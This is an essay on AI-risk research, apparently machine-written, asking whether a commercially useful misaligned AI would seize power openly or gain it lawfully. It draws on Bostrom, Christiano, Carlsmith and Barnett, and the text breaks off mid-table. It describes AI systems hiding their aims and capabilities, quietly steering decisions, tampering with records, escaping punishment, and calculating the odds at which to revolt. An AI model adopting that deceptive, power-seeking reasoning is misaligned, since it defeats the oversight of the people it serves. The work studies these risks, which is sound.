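# Whether a commercially successful misaligned AI would ever need to defect openly

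## What are the two pictures, and what counts as open defection?

Writers on AI risk have long discussed systems whose aims differ from those of their builders. In the best-known picture, the system behaves well while people can still stop it and turns on them once they can't. In a less familiar picture, the system sells useful work, people give it more access and authority because the work is good, and it gets what it wants without ever visibly turning on them. Which picture is closer to the truth affects what precautions people should take and how much an AI's years of good behaviour should reassure them.

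Suppose an AI system runs purchasing for several thousand manufacturers. It picks suppliers, negotiates prices, signs orders and pays invoices, all at lower cost than the departments it replaced. It also has a goal its owners don't share, which is for as much of the world's computing hardware as possible to run systems like itself. It cares about its clients' costs only because saving them money keeps their business.

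In one future, the AI saves its clients money for ten years. By then it controls so many payments, stocks and shipments that nobody could stop it, and it locks out its administrators, ignores the shutdown order and spends everything within reach on data centres. In the other future, it never defects openly. Clients renew their contracts, raise the limit on what it may order without review, and start asking its advice on where to build. Whenever two bids are equally good, it chooses the one that leads to more hardware being built. After thirty years, much of industry has shifted towards the AI's goals, although every contract is valid and no auditor has found anything to report.

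In both futures, the system is a *misaligned AI*, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. The term describes aims, so a misaligned AI may have no record of misconduct. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of how to detect real incidents, defines the term slightly more broadly, to include any AI whose goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. That definition could cover a harmless quirk that nobody planned and nobody minds, which the definition used here excludes.

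*Commercial success* means wide paid use of an AI system, which brings the system access, trust and autonomy. The income goes to the developer. When the purchasing system sells well, it gets a larger spending limit and fewer people check its orders.

That is a long way from being able to ignore a shutdown order and win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the stronger position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to prevail over all opposition combined. How much power that takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In *Superintelligence 7*, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group on the idea. One participant discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold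 gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing and get away with it. He did allow that a sudden change in which resources matter might leave a company that had 0.01% of the world's resources holding 90%.

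Even in hindsight, people disagree about who has had such an advantage. Joshua Fox, another participant, suggested that the United States may have had one in the first year of the atomic bomb. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities. An AI considering a strike would have to judge in advance whether it had such an advantage.

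### Four kinds of conduct

*Open defection* is a break with human authority that people can see, such as seizing resources or refusing shutdown. The lockout is a clear example. *Covert defection* is breaking rules while hiding it, as when the purchasing system alters a delivery record so that a supplier it favours wins the contract, or sabotages the trial of a competing product. *Lawful accumulation* is gaining wealth, access or authority by permitted means to serve aims people do not share. The system that settles ties between equal bids in its own favour is doing this, and so might Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which act to gain and keep influence whatever their final aim. Other systems do their job with no hidden aim.

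| Conduct | Is there an aim people would reject? | Does the AI break rules? | What can people see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open defection | Yes, in the cases at issue | Yes | The break itself |
| Covert defection | Yes, in the cases at issue | Yes | Good work, unless they catch it |
| Lawful accumulation | Yes | No | Good work |
| Good conduct with no hidden aim | No | No | Good work |

"It never defects openly" is true of everything in the table except open defection, so two people can agree that an AI will never defect openly while one expects honest service and the other expects decades of undetected fraud. The labels fit periods of conduct better than whole systems, because a system that will strike in ten years may engage only in lawful accumulation until then.

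An owner who sees only cooperation can't tell why an AI cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) distinguishes models that value cooperation from models that cooperate because it currently benefits them, and only the first kind keep cooperating when the end of the relationship is in sight. In the paper's example, a firm that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini as its procurement agent, expecting the same relationship-building manner, would get a model that defects 33 times more often. Defection here means exploiting a partner, not breaking with human authority, and the figure isn't evidence of a hidden aim. But it does show that a buyer can learn little about how the next version will behave from the last one's cooperation.

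Covert defection is hard to separate from lawful accumulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in certain problematic ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. These include resisting shutdown, trying to escape, taking unauthorised resources, manipulating users and misrepresenting facts that matter for safety, including its own motives. So if an auditor asks the purchasing system what it is trying to achieve and it falsely answers "low costs for my clients", it has defected covertly, even if every order it placed was proper. If nobody asks, it may have told no lie. *Scheming in the wild* treats concealing objectives as enough for scheming, even if the AI breaks no other rule. This report draws the line at lying, so an AI can still be accumulating lawfully if it keeps quiet about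 an aim nobody has asked about.

Some cases are still unclear. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies run internally, describes a misaligned AI making thousands of small optimisations at once that gradually change how an organisation makes decisions and who learns what. To the people watching, this consolidation of power might look natural and even beneficial. Whether it is covert defection depends on whether anyone had forbidden it, and probably nobody would have thought to.

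Carlsmith excludes voluntary transfers of power from "loss of control", provided that the AIs did not manipulate or coerce anyone into them. He describes the central cases of loss of control as flagrant, meaning that anybody watching would know something was going horribly wrong. He grants that a civilisation which hands most of its power to AIs that never go rogue "can still be bad", but he treats that as a separate problem and thinks writers on alignment have too often conflated the two.

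He also places loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum, according to how much power the AIs were given and how much they seized. At one end, a system with almost no power breaks out of a sealed laboratory. At the other, people have let AIs run the companies, courts and armies before any of them misbehaves. Commercial success moves a system towards the second end, where a strike needs less force because people have already given the AIs the means to carry it out. In his example, an AI can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it does most of the security work.

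### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The future with the lockout follows a scenario in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It begins with ordinary commercial AI. Cars, trains and military vehicles come to drive themselves, and there are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the software. Some people want tighter regulation and others want smarter systems, which do turn out to make fewer such errors. From this experience people draw a lesson that looks thoroughly empirical: "The smarter the AI, the safer it is."

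Meanwhile, a research group is testing a more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. The AI's behaviour becomes more reassuring as its intelligence increases. Anyone still worried has to argue against a history of false alarms, a clear trend in the data, industries with a lot of money at stake, and researchers who have waited their whole careers for this. The test results are also excellent, and the group lets the AI out.

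Bostrom accepts that the trend was real but claims it can reverse at "a kind of pivot point", beyond which greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous instead of safer. He calls this reversal the *treacherous turn*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to remake the world according to its own values.

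The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* entry gives two reasons why an AI would act differently after the pivot. Past a certain capability, it can take by force what it previously had to get by trade. It can also resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals, so it no longer needs to look friendly. An AI might gain one of these abilities before the other. If it could survive an attempted shutdown but could not take what it wanted by force, it might stop pretending to be friendly and still have strong reason to keep trading.

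Bostrom describes more than one route to the treacherous turn. In the familiar one, the AI cooperates so that it can gain strength and attack later. He warns against reading this too narrowly, because a patient AI need not care about its own survival. It might calculate that if its programmers terminate it, they will build a successor with a similar goal. It could then malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers think they have learned something from the post-mortem and trust the next system more. A purchasing AI of this sort would accept its own recall to help its successor gain that trust.

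An AI can also come to defect without having planned to from the start, by discovering a new means to its goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this in roughly the way everyone intended, by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money. It gets better at all this as it grows more capable, until it is intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it goes ahead and nobody can stop it. If it doesn't, it may hide the idea until it does, which puts it in the same position as the patient AI.

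Before the discovery, this AI was hiding nothing. Its goal was wrong from the start, but no action available to it had yet exposed the error, and an examiner who read all its plans would have found them innocent. In 2016 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued, according to the Alignment Forum entry, that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies gets complicated very quickly. This is a fair objection to strategic patience, which requires years of consistent pretense, but it has much less force in the sponsor case, where for a long time the AI has nothing to fake.

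### Barnett's picture without a strike

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who doubts that the strike will come, set the two pictures side by side in an outline that he posted for criticism. He breaks the picture with the strike into four steps:

1. People develop an AI agent, or a group of AIs acting as one, with values so different from ours that its ideal world would rank very low by our standards.
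2. While it is weak, it has an incentive to lie about those values so that nobody shuts it down.
3. Once it is powerful enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over the world.
4. With nothing left to constrain it, it reshapes the universe ruthlessly for its own ends, which is very bad for us.

Barnett accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects steps 3 and 4. In his alternative, the AIs keep compromising, trading and acting within a system of laws indefinitely, much as people do now. Because those laws would develop from today's institutions, he thinks people would probably keep substantial legal rights, and might keep a lot of wealth from their investments and property, even if they became relatively powerless.

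Barnett does not rely on developers giving AIs good values, or on AIs being candid about the values they have. His position therefore differs from that of someone who expects things to go well because alignment research will succeed. In step 2, his AIs lie about their motives, which Carlsmith already counts as rogue behaviour, so strictly his picture is one of lawful accumulation that begins with a covert defection.

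Barnett gives two reasons for rejecting step 3. The first is that a unified agent probably couldn't take over while it has competitors of comparable strength. He observes that among people, nations and businesses, it is rare for one to hold more than 80% of the power. The second is that even an AI able to seize everything would probably do better by working within the law. Either reason could be right even if the other is wrong.

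His AIs also get rich in their own right, which the purchasing system cannot do while its income belongs to its developer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a legal entity that would change this, the "A-corp", through which AI agents could hold assets. The paper considers the worry that A-corps would hasten a treacherous turn by giving AIs resources they could not easily assemble otherwise. It argues that misaligned agents would want resources anyway and would get them by less visible means, whereas the law can monitor an A-corp, confiscate its assets and dissolve it. This argument depends on courts being able to enforce orders against the A-corp, which by definition they can't do if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

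Barnett's outline has the AIs trading within the law "indefinitely", but he defends a more modest claim. He is mainly concerned with a violent takeover while people still widely regard humans as in charge. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years or so at maybe 10%. He says one is perhaps significantly more likely in the very long run, but he would leave that problem to our smarter descendants.

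## How could an AI gain power without breaking any rule?

Barnett's AIs bargain with people from a position of some strength. How an AI could reach such a position lawfully is a separate question, and Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests an answer. (Part I describes societies that steer by whatever they can measure, a danger that needs no AI with a hidden aim.)

### Why training might favour influence-seekers

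Christiano thinks machine learning could produce patterns that tend to expand their own influence, as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Such patterns can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back. In training, a developer in effect tries out a huge number of *policies*, or ways of choosing an action in a given situation, and keeps refining the ones that score well.

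This becomes possible when the policies understand the world well enough to predict what a good score leads to. Suppose one candidate version of the purchasing system aims to save its clients money, while another aims to get more data centres and predicts that the developer will release it only if it saves clients money. During training both place the same orders and get the same score, so the score gives the developer no reason to choose the honest one.

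Even if influence-seekers only do as well in training as systems with the intended aim, Christiano expects them to turn up often, because very many aims would make influence worth having, whereas the intended aim is a narrow target. He sees some hope in the fact that training changes a policy gradually, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to earn it a good score. But if its grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect when it becomes more sophisticated, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score just as well as making its idea of the goal slightly more accurate. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent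 it.

The argument depends heavily on how training chooses between aims that earn equal scores. If training reliably settles on the aim closest to the task, it hardly matters how many other aims would have scored as well. Goertzel's point about the difficulty of faking also has some force here, since the version that wants data centres has to work out what the developer is looking for, and the honest version skips that step. But Christiano thinks the same concern arises even if the selection happens outside a neural network, as when engineers improve an automated company by trial and error. A firm that sells purchasing software keeps the versions that retain clients, and a version with its own reasons for wanting to retain clients might be very good at it.

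A developer who knows all this might give authority only to systems that seem nice and straightforward. According to Christiano, seeming that way then becomes the best strategy for any system seeking authority. Testing for niceness can even make things worse unless the testers are very careful, because an influence-seeker will work hard to meet whatever standard they apply. He compares suppression to an immune system and says it works only while the suppressor understands something that the influence-seeker doesn't. Once AIs can outthink people, people will have to automate the suppression too, using systems produced by the same kind of training, with the same pressure towards seeking influence.

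In a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave an example of how punishment can misfire. If an AI disables a server and someone gives that behaviour a low reward, the AI might learn not to do such things, or it might learn to stop anyone from recording the low reward. Either lesson avoids the punishment, and Christiano said it was very unclear which one training would teach.

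An AI that gains power lawfully doesn't face this choice, because it does nothing that anyone would want to punish. The purchasing system earns a high reward even when it settles a tie in its own favour.

### From useful service to "bloodless revolutions"

In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems at first gain influence mostly by making themselves useful and looking innocuous. They might sell services that earn money for themselves and their owners, give reasonable-looking policy advice so that more people consult them, or try to help people feel happy, all of which they could do without lying.

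His main version ends in a sudden breakdown. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, people reach a point where they could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and the influence-seekers stop behaving as intended. This causes a lot of obvious destruction, after which people probably can't get rid of the systems that remain.

Christiano also thinks people could lose control without any overt catastrophe. As governments automate their police, bureaucracies and armies, human control comes to depend on a complicated system. In his scenario, a military leader one day gives an order and the system doesn't carry it out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but they have to act through the same system, and by then it may be too late. He adds that similar "bloodless revolutions" are possible if influence-seekers operate legally, or by manipulation and deception.

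Ignoring the order, as in the example, is open defection even if nobody dies. Only the legal route would count as lawful accumulation, and Christiano gives it half a sentence. He also warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. So the essay gives a reason to think that useful systems might be influence-seekers, but much less detail on how one could turn its usefulness into control without breaking any rule.

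### What can an AI accumulate if it owns nothing?

An obvious objection to this idea is that the purchasing system's income goes to its developer, and the system can buy things only on a client's behalf.

The law supports the objection, at least in the United States, where AI systems are not legal persons with rights and duties of their own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary, counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have made them law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The new laws mainly stop judges from granting AI systems legal rights. They change little in the short run, since AI systems had no such rights before.

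But the four laws don't settle whether something that isn't a person may run a corporation. A corporation is a legal person and can own property, and AI Frontiers' commentators think someone might be able to set one up with AI agents in charge. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further and forbid AI systems to own property or hold corporate office. Even under those bills, a human director could hold the office and sign whatever the AI proposed. The commentators oppose the bills as premature, though they accept that a powerful AI with legal rights might amass wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, and that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without any legal status.

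The objection is right about ownership, but people often direct resources they don't own. A purchasing manager with no shares in the company still decides which suppliers prosper. An AI in that position can accumulate permissions and delegated decisions, and people can come to rely on its advice and its users can grow attached to it.

Permissions are the most concrete of these. The purchasing system might start with permission only to view the stock records. After a good year, the client lets it sign orders below $10,000, and a few years later, orders below $1 million. The client still has the right to cancel these permissions immediately. But by then, the staff who used to place the orders have left, and the factory's schedules assume that parts will arrive when the system orders them. The client never cancels the permissions because doing so would stop production.

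In his talk, Christiano imagined permissions like these spreading across an economy. AIs run the warehouses, factories and data centres, write the large majority of code, do most trades and run most investment firms. Other AIs do most of the monitoring, because people can't follow events quickly enough. He said that none of this is necessarily bad. Even in the futures he is optimistic about, AIs eventually could take over if they all acted together, and things go well because people have waited until they can be confident that the AIs won't try.

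Advice can become control once nobody is able to judge it. Say a client asks the purchasing system where to build a new factory. It suggests three good sites, and the client chooses freely among them. If all three would justify new power lines that a data centre could also use, the AI achieves its aim whichever site the client picks. A second adviser from a different developer would help, provided it didn't share that aim and the client could follow a disagreement between the two. Christiano expects advice to get harder to judge. The less people understand a field, he says, the more they will simply do what the AI suggests, see what happens, and train the next system on the results.

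When a client delegates a decision, it doesn't even choose from a list. Suppose the purchasing system places orders worth $100 billion a year, and the two best bids are equally good for one-twentieth of that spending. The system can then send $5 billion a year to whichever suppliers suit its own aim, at no cost to any client. Over ten years it could decide which of two chipmakers survives, even though it owns none of the money.

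Attachment gives an AI power in a different way, by leading people to act on its behalf. If users are fond of an AI, or can't do their jobs without it, they will object when its developer wants to withdraw it, even if the AI doesn't ask them to.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Something like this happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, the longest run of any model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

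Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work, about 27% expressed an attachment to it as a companion or friend, and some did both. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the most vocal users objected to losing the model but not how many others felt the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot, according to Fortune (2025).

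Wu records that in November 2025, after OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back, a member of the company's technical staff who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The model stayed available for three more months.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners disputed that figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. OpenAI kept to its date, so the protests had kept the model available for about six more months.

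The campaign to save GPT-4o was still running in October 2026. A Chinese news report, ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), put the main petition at 23,930 signatures and called the model's return in August 2025 the movement's only victory. By October 2026, some supporters were asking OpenAI only to promise not to delete the model, and OpenAI hadn't answered. Developers can still build GPT-4o into their own software, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

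OpenAI gave GPT-4o a warm and agreeable manner, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update that made the model too flattering. People liked the model and protested when they lost it. The episode doesn't show any intent on GPT-4o's part, but a model can gain protection by being liked without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in its own right.

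The protests gave GPT-4o fairly weak protection. OpenAI gave way to its paying customers once, then withdrew the model when it had a replacement that most of them used. The protests may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with improved personalities and settings that let users adjust how warm the model is. A misaligned AI that cared about its successors, like Bostrom's patient one, might value that influence more than six extra months for itself. A developer would also find it much harder to withdraw a purchasing system that several thousand factories can't run without than a chatbot that some subscribers miss.

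### Soft power and hard power

*Soft power* protected GPT-4o. It is the ability to get people to do something through appeal, prestige or persuasion, whereas *hard power* is the ability to make them do it by force or threats. An AI that people like and consult has soft power, but loses it if they change their minds.

Permissions and delegated decisions can give an AI something between economic influence and hard power. A hospital's managers will hesitate to remove an AI that manages its electricity supply, even if the AI never threatens anyone. A government could also lawfully hand over hard power by letting AI systems run its police or its weapons, as in Christiano's example of the ignored order. Unless that happens, people will still control the army and the courts, and could take back what they have given to an AI with a great deal of economic influence. How much time they would have to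 do so depends partly on how fast its influence grows.

### How fast could a small share become a large one?

Suppose that AI systems with a common hidden aim direct 1% of the spending in an economy, and that the spending they direct grows faster than the rest. Let *s* be their share. The sums are easiest with the odds, *s*/(1 − *s*), which compare the share that the AIs direct with the share that they don't. If the two amounts grow continuously at yearly rates *g* and *h*, the odds after *t* years are

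odds(*t*) = odds(0) × e^((*g* − *h*)*t*)

For the AIs' share to grow from 1% to 50%, its ratio to the remaining share must rise 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1. The number of years this takes is ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the gap between the annual growth rates. With a gap of 20 percentage points, the AIs need about 23 years, and with a gap of 100 points, about 4.6 years.

| Gap in growth rates (percentage points a year) | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
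|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 20 | 12 | 23 | 34 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Christiano said in his talk that if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it doesn't take long to go from billions of dollars to trillions. If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, something that doubles every year would go from 1% to 50% of the total in about seven years.

The share also stays small for a long time. With a gap of 20 points, it is about 7% after ten years, 36% after twenty and 80% after thirty. People would therefore still direct more than nine-tenths of all spending at the end of the first decade.

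These figures rest on generous assumptions. The gap has to stay the same, although a fast-growing business usually slows down once it has won the easiest customers. The AIs have to act as a single bloc, because two hundred purchasing systems with two hundred different aims would each direct far less than half of the economy. Nothing can be lost to taxes or to profits that the owners spend on themselves.

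Directing half of all spending is also much less than controlling half of the economy. If the AIs can follow their own aim only when two bids are equally good, and this is true of one-twentieth of what they spend, they can direct only 2.5% of the economy's spending towards what they want. To direct more, they would have to give clients a slightly worse deal and hope that nobody noticed, or persuade clients to want something different.

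The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the AI owns property, intervention might mean new taxes or confiscation. If it owns nothing, clients could simply decline to raise its spending limit, since its share grows only when they let it direct more money.

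## When would keeping the rules pay better than seizing power?

The purchasing system has a good reason to keep its clients happy as long as they can refuse to raise its spending limit. But if it could also take what it wants by force, it would have to compare the two options. Carlsmith describes this comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The AI weighs its favourite plan for taking over against the best plan that doesn't involve taking over, which he calls the *best benign alternative*, and it attempts a takeover only if it prefers the takeover plan.

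Many AIs would never compare keeping the rules with seizing power. To make that comparison, an AI has to act on plans and stick to them, consider takeover as one of those plans, and care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then bring benefits. For example, conquering the world won't help an AI fetch coffee within five minutes if the conquest takes longer than that. The purchasing system plausibly meets all these conditions, because it plans years ahead and cares how much computing hardware exists.

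### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith breaks the comparison into five factors. *Non-takeover satisfaction* is how much the AI values its best benign alternative. The purchasing system can already steer some orders towards data centres, so it gets something from carrying on as it is. *Ambition* is how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover, leaving aside how it got there. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes the steps a takeover requires. If the purchasing system hates lying, it will dislike a plan that requires lying to every client for a year, even if the plan is sure to work. The other two factors are its estimated *chance of success* and its *aversion to failure*, or how much it dislikes the futures in which it tries and loses.

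Whether an AI would want to seize power depends on which takeovers are possible. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who would happily accept rule over a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The purchasing system would have a similar problem if it could take over only by wrecking the world's chip factories. If it needed help from AIs with other aims, it would also have to share what it gained.

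Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for worrying about takeover, which he finds in the work of Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high probability of success and by many different routes. If that is true, most of the five factors stop mattering. The AI can ignore how bad failure would be because it almost certainly won't fail. It can find a route that avoids anything it is inhibited about doing. Even a slight ambition is enough, because the AI gives up almost nothing by acting on it.

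Bostrom imagines an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds this silly example instructive because it shows how little Bostrom assumes the AI would risk or give up by attempting takeover. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of ending with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the AI would do better not to try.

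In reply to a commenter, Carlsmith wrote that he knows of no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs without an easy path to takeover. He sees a catalogue of challenges that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. He isn't claiming that AIs are safe whenever takeover is difficult. For an AI without an easy path, whether keeping the rules is the better option depends on the size of each factor.

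### At what odds would an AI rebel?

Suppose total control would give an AI 100 units of resources, a failed revolt would leave it with nothing, and keeping the rules would give it 5. Let *u*(*x*) be the value it places on having *x* units, and let *p* be its chance of success. If it maximises expected value, it rebels when

*p* > (*u*(5) − *u*(0)) / (*u*(100) − *u*(0))

For an AI that values every unit equally, the threshold is 5/100, or 5%, so it would go ahead with a plan that had a 10% chance of success. For an AI that values resources in proportion to their square root, each extra unit matters less than the one before, and the threshold rises to √5/√100, or about 22%. An AI that is completely satisfied with 5 units gains nothing from the other 95, so it has no reason to rebel even if it is certain to win.

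The thresholds rise if the lawful path improves from 5 units to 50.

| How the AI values resources | Rebels above this chance if the lawful path gives 5 units | Rebels above this chance if the lawful path gives 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 5% | 50% |
| By their square root | 22% | 71% |
| 5 units satisfy it fully | Never | Never |

Inhibition and aversion to failure raise the thresholds too. If the AI that values every unit equally and has a lawful path worth 5 dislikes the necessary steps as much as it would dislike losing 50 units, winning is worth only 50, and its threshold rises from 5% to 10%. If instead failure is as bad for it as losing 20 units, the threshold is 25/120, or about 21%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* argues that with a large enough penalty for confrontation, no gain from carrying on would make up for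 it. But somebody has to be willing to impose the penalty. In the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned AI trades instead of stealing only while people would find it worthwhile to punish theft.

### Barnett's case for law and trade

Barnett thinks an AI would usually do better by keeping the rules, even if it could take over. In January 2024, in a passage that a commenter on Carlsmith's essay later quoted, he argued that an easy takeover isn't necessarily worth attempting. The AI would also have to expect seizing everything to be better, after all the drawbacks, than getting very rich legally. In his example, an AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips.

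He thinks war compares badly with this because it is wasteful and risky. It uses up resources that could have produced something, and it gives everyone whose aims it threatens a reason to fight back, including other misaligned AIs, which don't want to be conquered either. People might discover the plan too early, catch the AI trying to recruit allies, or defeat it.

A commenter objected that these drawbacks are just reasons why takeover wouldn't be easy, so Barnett was really disputing Carlsmith's premise. Barnett replied that an AI might be able to take over easily and still calculate that doing so would leave it one paperclip worse off. He added that as takeover becomes easier, its benefits can shrink relative to those of compromise. The purchasing system would gain little by overthrowing clients who were already too weak to get in its way.

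Suppose a war over the 100 units destroys a tenth of them, so that victory gives the AI 90. If the lawful path gives it 5 and it values every unit equally, the chance of winning it needs to justify fighting rises only from 5% to about 5.6%. If the lawful path gives it 95, it shouldn't fight even if it is certain to win. So the waste Barnett describes makes little difference to an AI that gets almost nothing under the law, but could be decisive for one that can lawfully get nearly everything it wants.

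Barnett also says that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. If differing values were enough to make powerful agents seize power, many more would have tried.

This is good evidence that a difference in values isn't enough by itself. It is weaker evidence about an AI with an easy path to takeover, because no person has ever had one. People also tend to dislike large gambles. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, suggests that this aversion is plausibly a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world. An AI that valued every unit equally might behave quite differently from a person in the same position.

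### Is the war cheap beside the prize?

One reply to Barnett's outline was that an AI might have far more to gain than anything on Earth. If it could go on to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy, its losses from a war on Earth might be negligible by comparison, even if rebuilding took fifty years.

Whether that is right depends on how patient the AI is. If it cares equally about each of the next billion years, it loses only one twenty-millionth of the total by waiting fifty years. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, a prize of 100 units fifty years away is worth less than 1 unit to it now, so it would rather have the 5 units it can get lawfully. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also finds patience dangerous, and concludes that an essentially immortal and highly rational AI might take over at the slightest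 opportunity.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption of extreme patience is a weak point in the classic argument. Developers will want AIs that can pursue a goal such as making money over the next year, but that doesn't mean they will produce AIs that care about the next billion years.

Patience also makes the lawful path more attractive, since a patient AI can take centuries to get rich. Such an AI cares about the share of resources it expects to hold lawfully in the long run. It has much less to gain from seizing power if it expects 95% of the stars than if it expects 5% and thinks people will keep the rest.

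### Would an AI with alien aims value the lawful path at all?

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay was more pessimistic, and thought such AIs would value their best benign alternative at very close to zero. This commenter expects almost no overlap between the AIs' values and ours, and doubts that people could successfully commit to sharing the future with an AI in return for its cooperation. If the benign alternative were worth only 0.1 units out of 100, an AI that valued every unit equally would rebel if its chance of success were above 0.1%. An AI that valued units by their square root would still need only about a 3% chance.

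Parties that share no aims can still trade. The purchasing system's clients care about costs and the system cares about data centres, yet both benefit. Barnett's AI can buy paperclips from a manufacturer who doesn't value them for their own sake. The AI needs something people will accept in exchange, and permission to use what it gets.

Getting permission to pursue its aim is the harder part for a misaligned AI. Forethought points out that if such an AI openly started making paperclips today, people would quickly modify it or shut it down. So under present arrangements, the commenter may be nearly right about an AI that can't pursue its aim through its job, even though trade doesn't require shared values.

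People's suspicion can also make honesty worthless to an AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether it is aligned and the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. A capable AI that reveals its ability therefore gets nothing. If hiding that ability has few drawbacks and usually works, the AI does better by hiding it, whether or not it is aligned. In this game, an AI can have good reason to deceive people without planning to take over.

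The pessimistic commenter also expected trouble from any attempt to make good behaviour the AI's best option, because the AIs would choose plans that looked benign but shifted power further in their favour. For example, the purchasing system might recommend that a client connect its warehouses, bank accounts and power supply to a single platform. This could be excellent advice that saved the client money every year, but it would also make a later revolt easier.

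The thresholds in the table come from comparing revolt with permanent obedience, so we can't use them to predict when an AI would revolt. Suppose the purchasing system has a 20% chance of winning now, and expects a 50% chance in ten years if it behaves well until then. If 100 units are at stake and every unit has equal value, revolt is worth 20 units today and 50 in ten years, while permanent obedience is worth 5. Unless something makes it hurry, it should behave well for ten years and then revolt.

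### What commercial success changes

Commercial success can give the purchasing system a bigger budget and more freedom, which let it achieve more of its goals within the rules but also make a revolt more likely to succeed. Whether it would ever rebel depends on whether its expected gain from a revolt grows faster than its gain from following the rules.

The following figures are invented, but they show how close the race can be.

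| Reach of the AI | Units from the lawful path | Threshold if it values every unit equally | Threshold with square-root values | Chance that a revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 5 | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| Hundreds of clients | 15 | 15% | 39% | 10% |
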